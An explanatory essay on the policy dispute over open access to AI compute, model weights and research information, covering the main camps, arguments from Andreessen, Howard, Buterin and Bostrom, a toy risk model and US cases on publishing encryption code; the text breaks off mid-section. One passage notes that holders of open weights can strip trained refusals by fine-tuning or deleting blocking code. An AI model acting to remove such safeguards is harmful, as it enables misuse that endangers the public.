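# Freedom and safety in AI governance: the dispute over open access to compute, models and information

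## What open access to AI means and who argues over it

Open access to AI means people outside a handful of companies and governments can use the computing power that AI runs on, download AI models, and read how developers made them. Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about how far this should go, especially for frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Opponents of open access think these models are too powerful to distribute, while supporters think their power is a reason not to centralise control of them.

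Some people fear both the misuse of AI and the concentration of control over it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that more capable systems could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but still objects to letting a few private companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems. The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, treat openness as a question of who controls AI, who benefits from it and who is accountable for its failures.

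### Compute, models and information

A language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is essentially a large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model vast amounts of text and adjusts its billions or trillions of weights until it predicts text well (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The weights then hold much of what the model has learned, and running the model means using them to compute an answer. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 30 countries and international bodies helped guide. Running one is far cheaper per answer, but the user needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion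 weights, while other models are small enough for a laptop or phone.

Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models. A person with some compute can run a downloaded model in private and adapt it, but training a new one takes a great deal more. Few people own much compute, and most consumers and businesses use frontier models on machines belonging to cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, as the policy writer Dean Ball observed in Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, written before open models caught up with GPT-4. A cloud company can therefore cut a user off by refusing an account, a chipmaker can refuse a sale, and a government can forbid the account or the sale. Since 2022 the United States has limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips through export controls, which are rules that require a licence to send goods,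 software or technology abroad or to foreigners.

A shortage of computing power can block access much as a refusal does. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Lambert (2026) reports in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that start-ups which run open models for customers struggle to find chips because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much of the capacity.

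Access to models takes two main forms. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The developer can read requests, refuse some, change the model, or end the service. In June 2026, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Anthropic shut down its newest models for everyone in order to comply with a US order barring foreign nationals from using them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, then run and modify them without anyone's permission.

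Hosting sites and developers can still deny the public access to an open-weight model before anyone downloads it. Most of these models reach the public through Hugging Face, a hosting site with more than 3 million models and 18 million users. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the site for $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that it would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. The developers matter more than the host because they can stop publishing models. Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, calls the present releases a courtesy because the companies behind them have not promised to release their most capable systems. Users also depend on fewer developers than one would expect from the size of the site. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from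 Hugging Face, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

Information covers the research papers, the training code and the training data. Siegel distinguishes the code that runs a model from the code that built it, and thinks people need the second kind more. With it and the data, an outsider can check what shaped a model's answers and, given enough compute, build a comparable model. The usual obstacle is that developers keep these materials to themselves, but governments have occasionally restricted information too. In the 1990s the United States tried to control the export of encryption software, and EFF fought those controls in court.

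Compute, models and information are each of little use alone. Someone who has the weights of Kimi K3 but no data centre can do little with them. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who download a frontier model can use it, but cannot become a frontier laboratory without the compute for training.

### Open-weight and open-source models

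Strictly speaking, an "open source" AI model must come with more than its weights, although many people use the term for any downloadable model. In ordinary software, programmers change a program by editing its source code. They cannot edit a model's weights in the same way, because nobody can read a trillion numbers and see why they have the values they have. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, therefore lists four things that a person needs to modify an AI system properly: the software that prepared the training data, the software that trained the system, the resulting weights, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. An open-weight release need include only the weights, usually with some code for running them. Meta's Llama models also fall short of open source because their licence restricts what users may do.

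Bengio and colleagues rank the options for releasing a model from least to most open. In the first, only the developer can use the model. Next come access through a single app, access through an API, and access through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on their own examples. These four options count as closed. Open weights come next, followed by releases that add the training code and data under a licence with restrictions, and then releases that add them without restrictions.

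How much the last two rungs matter depends on the user. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes many users who want to run or adapt a model and would gain little from knowing how its developer derived the weights. A hospital or a ministry that has to vouch for a system may find that information more useful. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned in Scientific American that users of an open-weight model may not know what is in it or whether it passes on their data. Writers on all sides use the labels loosely, and those who defend "open-source AI" are very often defending open weights.

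OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models but keep their most capable models closed. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

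### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct the model for every user by changing it on its own servers. If the developer has published the weights, it can release a corrected version but can't make people switch to it. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete the original from their sites. Bengio and colleagues think deleting it is a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere.

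The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Requests to a closed model pass through the company's servers, where staff or software can spot an account that keeps asking for help with malware and close it. A request to a downloaded model never leaves the user's machine. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* says the power to revoke access comes from the contract between a provider and its customers, so it never applied to anyone who was not a customer. The largest open-weight models are a partial exception, because they need data-centre hardware that most people rent, and the firm renting it out can at least ask who the customer is. Ball's essay favoured requiring cloud companies to ask.

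Safeguards are also weaker on open-weight models. Developers train both open and closed models to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Researchers are working on models that resist such tampering, but Bengio and colleagues judge the results uncertain so far.

The two sides hardly differ on these facts. In July 2026, more than 150 companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website in favour of open models. Its signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic, which did not sign, says the same in *Our position on open-weights models*. People who favour open release often value this permanence because a government can pressure a company into switching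 off a closed model, while copies on private machines keep working.

Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### The camps

Accelerationists want developers to build and spread AI as fast as possible, with few restrictions. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz holds similar views. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, it worries that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that whoever supplies such tools will shape the norms that come with them. Speed and openness can conflict, however. Ball, who had called open-source AI essential in the earlier essay, is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and argued in July 2026 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist"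 because they discourage investment in the next frontier model. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* disputed that claim from its own pro-market position.

Free-market libertarians, including the Cato Institute and the magazine *Reason*, distrust any rule that makes people ask the government before they build or publish something. The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, shares this view. Chilson and Whitehair (2024) answered a US government consultation on open weights on its behalf, in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. The R Street Institute, another free-market group, argues in *Model Panic* that American fear of open models helps China gain ground. These writers still accept some role for law. Juan Londono, a policy analyst at Cato, defends a "light-touch approach"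 and adds that this does not oblige the government to do nothing.

Civil-liberties groups argue from free speech and privacy. EFF holds that the US Constitution protects publishing software as a form of expression, and it sees the same issue in attempts to restrict AI models. Human-rights campaigners have more immediate worries. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, draws on work with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. A dissident who plans a protest with a closed model leaves a record on a company's servers, and the authorities may later ask for it. Gladstein concedes that models that fit on a phone are still too weak to be the assistants activists need.

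Some companies gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and Lambert says it supports open models because it does not want to depend on a few giant customers who might design their own chips. Moonshot lacks the computers to serve all its users, so it profits when other firms host its model. Google and OpenAI rely mainly on closed models but also signed the July letter, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some critics accuse Anthropic of protecting its own business, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow. This seems a fair warning about motives, but it does not settle whether any of the arguments are right.

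Safety-first advocates want to make building or releasing the most capable AI conditional on tests, permission or limits. Many of them work at the laboratories. Willison (2026) notes that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* four days after the date of the industry letter. Others are academic researchers, candidates for office who promise regulation, or campaigners who want to pause or ban AI development. The camp is not united against open weights. Alexander, who belongs to the camp and was also neutral, reported in August 2026 that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on the subject. Some have proposed policies that would rule out open-weight models, but they present this as a side effect.

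Few people in these camps hold the extreme positions their opponents attribute to them. Anthropic says that it has never sought a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited rules. The signatories of the industry letter want protections that respond to demonstrated harms. The camps disagree mainly about who must produce the evidence, and when. Amodei wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, and would base the release decision on the results. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* puts the burden on the regulator. It argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default, and that officials should restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot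 reduce at lower cost.

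## The arguments for spreading AI widely and for restricting it

Supporters of open access make several different arguments, often without distinguishing them. Some want AI to arrive fast because they think delay will lead to deaths. Others think power does less harm when many people hold it than when a few do, or that people have a right to own computers and publish software whatever the consequences. Evidence that a model is dangerous weakens some of these arguments more than others. People who favor restriction mainly fear that some future capability will let a handful of people do enormous damage.

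### Andreessen and the cost of delay

The investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) picked out its vision of 50 billion people settling other planets. Most of the manifesto is a string of sentences that begin "We believe", so a reader has to piece the argument about AI together:

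1. Technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and growth makes lives longer and better.
2. Free markets steer technology better than central planners do, because no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers.
3. AI will prevent deaths, in medicine and elsewhere.
4. So people who slow AI down cause deaths that it would have prevented. Andreessen calls this "a form of murder", in a passage that 404 Media quoted.

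The last step of Andreessen's argument counts only the deaths that delay causes. If powerful AI can also kill people, going slower might prevent more deaths than it causes, and Andreessen estimates neither number. The argument also supports speed more than openness, because a single company could save the same lives by building medical AI quickly without ever publishing its model weights.

The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises Andreessen's case for openness, from an essay of June 2023. He wanted big companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they could, and open-source AI to spread without barriers. He feared that big companies would use false claims of risk to win a government-protected cartel. A month later Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that their lobbying was meant to shield them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He likened this to an economists' story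 about Prohibition, in which Baptists supplied the moral case for banning alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022, and Andreessen put its label in his Twitter handle. Its founders describe growth and intelligence as products of a process rooted in thermodynamics, which nobody can usefully steer from above. Andreessen, quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The thermodynamic idea is the weakest part of the case, because even if technology did advance by its own momentum, people might not like the result.

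### Howard, Buterin and the safety of dispersed power

A more careful argument came from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai. In 2023 several researchers and legislators were proposing that governments license the development of powerful models. Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, answered that licensing could bring about the disaster it was supposed to prevent:

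1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it.
2. A regulator who wants such a guarantee must therefore keep people away from the model itself and allow them only a narrow, supervised service.
3. The companies that run the service keep full access. So does anyone who can afford to train a model or is willing to steal one.
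4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, these few groups will have an enormous advantage over everyone else.
5. Large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation.

Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and support open development, so that society could study the strongest models and defend itself. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, drew on history to make the same point, arguing that the greatest risks have come from the people who control a technology. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter to readers of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, gave an example from 2026, when the US government and Anthropic, within two weeks of each other, restricted what others could do with frontier models.

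The second premise can be challenged, because a regulator willing to accept some risk does not need a guarantee and can let the public have any model that passes a test. The fourth premise is a conditional that both camps use. If AI never becomes extremely powerful, a monopoly over it is an ordinary competition problem and misuse is an ordinary crime problem. As AI becomes more powerful, both monopoly and misuse by anyone with a copy become more dangerous.

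Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to the manifesto in November 2023 with what he called d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Accelerationists and their opponents both tend to produce plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power", in words that Unchained quotes.
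2. Technologies differ in whom they help. Some favour attackers, and others, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, favour defenders.
3. Where defence is strong, people can stay safe without a powerful ruler to protect them.
4. So inventors and funders should speed up the defensive technologies in particular.

Buterin accepts some limits on the spread of AI. In a January 2025 follow-up, he favoured making users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed an approval each week. The bodies could only approve all the chips or none, so nobody could exempt an ally. Few libertarians would support this scheme, but it shows that someone can fear centralised control as much as Howard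 does and still want a way to slow AI in an emergency.

### Openness as a right

The rights argument is shorter and does not depend on any prediction about AI:

1. People may own tools and publish information as long as they do not violate anyone else's rights.
2. A computer is a tool, and a model's weights are information.
3. So nobody should need permission to own compute or to download, run or publish a model. The state may punish those who go on to harm someone.

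EFF makes the constitutional argument for the freedom to publish software, claiming that publishing it is protected expression. The policy paper from a16z defines open-source software by four freedoms: to use it, study it, modify it and share it. But developers choose whether to grant these freedoms, and the definition does not oblige anyone to publish.

The argument from property rights differs from Howard's argument for dispersing power. If a government forced Anthropic to publish its weights, someone who cares only about dispersal might welcome it because it would spread power, but a believer in property rights would have to oppose it. Proof that a monopoly made everyone safer would refute the dispersal argument but not the property rights argument.

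Hardly anyone applies the first premise without exceptions, though. Most people, including most libertarians, accept that a private citizen should not be allowed to keep nerve gas at home, even if it has not hurt anybody. A libertarian who grants this still has to decide whether a given model is more like a printing press or more like nerve gas, and that depends on how dangerous the model is.

### Bostrom and cheap mass destruction

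The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His argument about individuals and small groups runs:

1. People keep inventing things, and they cannot un-invent them.
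2. Some invention may make mass destruction cheap and easy.
3. If enough people are able to cause it, a few of them will, whatever the punishment. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual".
4. States cannot at present watch everyone closely enough to stop them all.
5. Unless that changes, such an invention makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, but thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it doesn't.

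Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If a government banned research in nuclear physics, excluded students would guess the secret, foreign scientists would rediscover it, and an opponent of the ban might publish it on principle. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

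An attack that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, one success anywhere would threaten civilisation. This is why safety-first advocates worry more about biological misuse than about most other kinds.

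Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need hundreds of willing users or just one. A complete defence would therefore require surveillance of a kind no state has attempted. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software flags suspicious movements and officers review the alerts. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It would have to be in place before the dangerous discovery, since a blogger might turn a published result into a recipe within days.

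Most of today's safety-first proposals are closer to the milder measures in the same paper. One is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories do not need their own synthesis machines. Another is to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Bostrom had proposed this in 2002 as "differential technological development". It is nearly the same as Buterin's fourth premise, though Bostrom is much more willing to have governments do it.

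Protection may still arrive too late. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei worried that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He thought defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Vaccines have to be tested, manufactured and administered, whereas a software company can send out a patch overnight, so wide access to AI could favour defenders in software but attackers in biology.

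### Why one release is enough

Bostrom's scenario requires someone malicious or reckless. In 2016, he, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises even when everyone means well. In their example, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV. Publishing their work might help people develop defences or help somebody build a weapon. Each scientist judges honestly whether to publish, and any one of them can do so alone. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic scientist, who is also the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

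The chance that someone releases a harmful model grows with the number of laboratories able to release it. Suppose that release would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory has a 10% chance of thinking otherwise. If the laboratories judge independently, the chance of release is 10% with one laboratory, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Once one laboratory publishes the model's weights, the others cannot reverse the decision. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that each member of such a group give weight to the others' views, for instance by acting only if most of the group would.

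The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If five agencies could each block a beneficial model, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the model would be blocked 41% of the time. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument against letting any single party, including a regulator, decide alone.

### Whether the remedy creates the tyrant

Libertarians usually answer Bostrom by arguing that the surveillance he describes would be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent. The officers who watch the freedom tags would be as likely as anyone else to be cruel or reckless. They would also hold more power than anyone they watched, and if they abused it, nobody would be left to stop them. Howard has a similar worry, on a smaller scale, about the companies that run supervised AI services.

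Bostrom concedes much of this argument. He writes that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end for good if a pernicious ideology captured a world government. He doesn't say whether the benefits of stronger government outweigh the drawbacks, and he says little about the drawbacks because he thinks people know them well. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias. He thought a study that looks for new reasons to strengthen government should look just as hard for new ways strong government could go wrong.

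Hanson also doubted that individuals were becoming more destructive, because he had never seen a data series showing it. He cited Sandberg, who had compared the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. This is a reasonable challenge to the claim that the danger has been rising for centuries. It is weaker when applied to AI, because Hanson wrote in 2018, when no AI model could guide an amateur through the steps of an attack. Whether current models can do so has to be measured, and the later section on OpenAI's gpt-oss discusses this.

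Keeping AI in a few hands would not remove every danger Bostrom describes. Another class of black ball gives powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, and he lists AI among its possible sources. He says stronger domestic surveillance might make that problem worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that controlled their people effectively.

Safety-first advocates argue that people who fear a surveillance state have a reason to support modest restrictions early, and libertarians seem to underrate this argument. Guarding the weights of a few closed models requires locks on some data centres and checks on some staff. If a dangerous model were on a million private computers, a state could stop misuse only by monitoring private computers. Bostrom expects that the public would demand such monitoring after the loss of a few cities. The argument works only if the early restrictions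 stay modest and the danger is real, and libertarians doubt both.

### Sacks and Amodei on regulatory capture

The dispute became personal in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that, according to people he trusted, Dario Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. Amodei had faced similar charges after publishing an essay on AI policy in June. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* complained that his fears were convenient for a company that wanted to crush its competitors.

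Amodei replied on X on 15 August that the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely was false. He argued that fair procedures can spread power, just as courts protect weak people better than mob justice does. He also said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help their smaller rivals. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The tests Anthropic has urged on the federal government would be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

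Sacks answered two days later in nine posts. He summarised the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." According to *分散还是集中？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Sacks relied on the economist George Stigler's theory that industries end up shaping regulation for their own benefit, because they have money and a concentrated interest in the rules while the public is scattered and unorganised. Sacks pointed to the former Biden officials whom Anthropic had hired, its large government-affairs department, and a network of sympathetic organisations. He called Amodei's proposal a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China raced ahead.

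Amodei's exemptions are good evidence against the crudest charge, that the rules would crush start-ups with paperwork, but they don't fully answer Stigler's argument. A start-up that succeeds will eventually cross the threshold, and by then the older companies may have helped write the tests and trained the people who run them. Libertarians aren't the only people who worry about this. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

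Sacks's argument is also too broad. Aviation and medicine have well-organised firms and scattered customers too, yet few people would abolish safety rules for aircraft. Kahn notes that large restaurant chains cope with regulation more easily than small ones, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is imperfect, since Sacks objects mainly to waiting for approval before each release, and restaurants don't need approval for each new dish. Amodei prefers a comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration. In his June essay, he wanted frontier models to pass tests as aeroplanes do, and officials to be able to block or withdraw those that failed. Officials could not withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so they could only block it beforehand.

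Amodei and Howard partly agree about the concentration of power. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few AI companies. He blames scaling laws, the observed pattern of models improving as developers use more compute on them. He thinks open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever owns the most chips. If he is right, Howard's remedy is weaker than it looks. The later discussion of who can run and train open models tests this claim. According to TechFeed, Baker thought the July letter supporting open models had settled the argument, but many of its signatories profit from such models.

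Whichever institution is in charge will also need people to trust it. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), Amodei told his critics that ordinary people trust neither companies nor governments. That is awkward for him as well as for Sacks, because a testing agency would depend on both companies and governments.

### A toy model of how many people should hold a dangerous model

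Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023) responded to Howard's essay by suggesting that economists put its argument into a formal model. A very simple model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows what the two camps would have to disagree about.

Suppose N people or organisations hold a powerful AI model, and each independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them causes one is (1−p)^N, so the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1−(1−p)^N. Suppose also that a sole holder has a 10% chance of seizing power in a year. Several holders can seize power only if they all join the plot, and each independently has a 10% chance of being willing. With three holders, the chance of tyranny is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. This calculation counts a catastrophe and a seizure of power as equally bad.

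| Yearly chance of catastrophe per holder (p) | Catastrophe risk, 100 holders | Catastrophe risk, 1 million holders | Safest number of holders | Number about as dangerous as a sole holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 3 | 105 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 63% | 6 | 105,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 9 | 105 million |

Each extra holder adds about p to the risk of catastrophe and cuts the risk of a successful plot by nine-tenths. With p at one in a million, a sixth holder lowers the plot risk from 0.001% to 0.0001%, which is more than the risk it adds. A seventh would lower the plot risk by slightly less than it adds to the risk of catastrophe. The safest number of holders is small in every row because the plot risk falls so quickly with each one added.

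The last column matters more for open access. If all 18 million users of Hugging Face held a model and p were one in a million, a catastrophe within the year would be practically certain. If p were one in a billion, the risk would be about 1.8%, well below the 10% risk from a sole holder. So two people who agree on every other assumption can reach opposite conclusions about open release if they disagree about p.

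p is the product of two factors: the share of holders who want to cause a catastrophe, and the chance that such a person succeeds with the model and would have failed without it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If one holder in a million would try, and one in a thousand of those would succeed only because of the model, p is one in a billion. Most technical research on open-weight models concerns the second factor, the marginal risk.

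The model fails in several cases, which do not all favour the same side. One is that a government may coerce every holder at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a state takes control of all the AI companies within its borders. Adding a fourth or a ninth company in the same country then cannot bring the risk below 1%. Suppose also that the state cannot take control once 10,000 people around the world have copies. If each holder's own risk, p, is one in a billion, the total risk with 10,000 holders is 0.001%, far lower than with nine companies. If p is one in a million, the risk is about 1% either way, and if p is one in 100,000, the risk with 10,000 holders is much higher, at 9.5%. This is probably the best argument for open weights as a protection against tyranny, but it works only if p is low.

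Failures may also be linked. Three companies with the same investors and the same chip supplier might not decide independently whether to join a plot. If they always acted together, the risk would be 10% again, as with a sole holder. If ordinary users run identical copies of a model, the copies share the same flaws. Bad years might then come less often than the formula predicts, but the damage would be greater because a trick that worked on one copy would work on all of them. A few vetted laboratories may well have a lower p than the public, so p could also rise as access widens.

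Wider access may instead improve defence, as Howard and the signatories of the July letter expect, in which case p falls as N grows. In the model, if the number of holders rises from 100 to a million, keeping the yearly risk at 0.01% requires p to fall from one in a million to one in ten billion. The extra defenders would have to make each holder 10,000 times less dangerous. That does not seem absurd for software, where one person's fix can protect everybody. It is much harder to believe for pandemics, given the delays that worry Amodei.

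Finally, the model covers one year, and the number of holders, N, is easier to raise than to lower because a developer can't withdraw weights once they are published. This favours starting with few holders, since the developer can still publish the weights next year. Howard would reply that a small group with that much power might use the year to stop anyone else from ever joining it.

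## Encryption code, AI research and pathogen data: when information may be restricted

A government that wants few people to have a dangerous model must at some point block a publication. The First Amendment makes this difficult in the United States because judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it is published. How much protection AI would get depends largely on three older cases about encryption software, the hydrogen bomb and DVDs, none of which reached the Supreme Court.

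### A licence to publish Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and two short computer programs, which he wanted to show to other cryptographers. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need one to "export" the paper, the programs, or a set of instructions in plain English.

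Bernstein sued in February 1995, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The State Department then conceded that he could publish the paper, but not the programs. A trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled for him in 1996, and again in 1997 after President Clinton moved the controls to the Commerce Department. Under the Commerce rules, a researcher could print encryption code in a book without a licence, but needed one to export the same code on a floppy disk or post it on a website that foreigners could reach.

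The government had a serious reason for all this. Foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use good encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence. Two of the three appeal judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) nevertheless found the rules unconstitutional. They reasoned as follows:

1. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read. A computer can use it only after another program has translated it into object code.
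2. Cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.
3. Source code used in this way is therefore expression. It can also make a computer do something, but the judges refused to let "one drop" of functionality cancel its protection.
4. A licence to publish it is a prior restraint, which needs strict safeguards such as a firm deadline and prompt review by a court.
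5. The export rules had neither. Officials judged each case by "national security and foreign policy interests", could escape the 90-day limit by referring an application to the President, and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They thought much software was surely not expressive, and in a footnote they gave no opinion on object code. They also noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would put the nation in immediate danger. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who obtain such code want to use it rather than discuss it. Most people who download an AI model also want to use it rather than discuss it.

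### What survives of the ruling

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let anyone post public encryption source code online without a review, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed restrictions on some public object code as well.

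Bernstein returned to the trial court, arguing that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to his press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (cr.yp.to, 2003), a government lawyer told the court in October 2002 that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules. Patel ended the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. The Clearinghouse attributes the dismissal to lack of standing, while Bernstein's timeline on cr.yp.to says the dispute was not ripe. In *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), the law blog discourse.net complained that the government had relaxed its rules whenever it looked likely to lose. That seems right, though American software companies also stood to gain from easier exports.

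So the opinion people usually mean when they say "code is speech" binds no court. Peter Junger, a law professor who brought a similar case in Ohio, pointed out in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that his own case is the leading authority. In *Junger v. Daley*, decided in April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling binds federal courts in only four states, and Chief Judge Boyce Martin, who wrote it, added that national security can outweigh protected speech, as quoted in Linux Today's *Source Code is Protected under the First Amendment*. So when EFF applied "code is speech" to limits on AI models in 2026, it relied on a principle that several courts have accepted, though none has settled how much protection it gives.

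### The hydrogen bomb article

Twenty years before the Bernstein ruling, a court did stop a publication. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked it to check the article's accuracy. The department replied that parts were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

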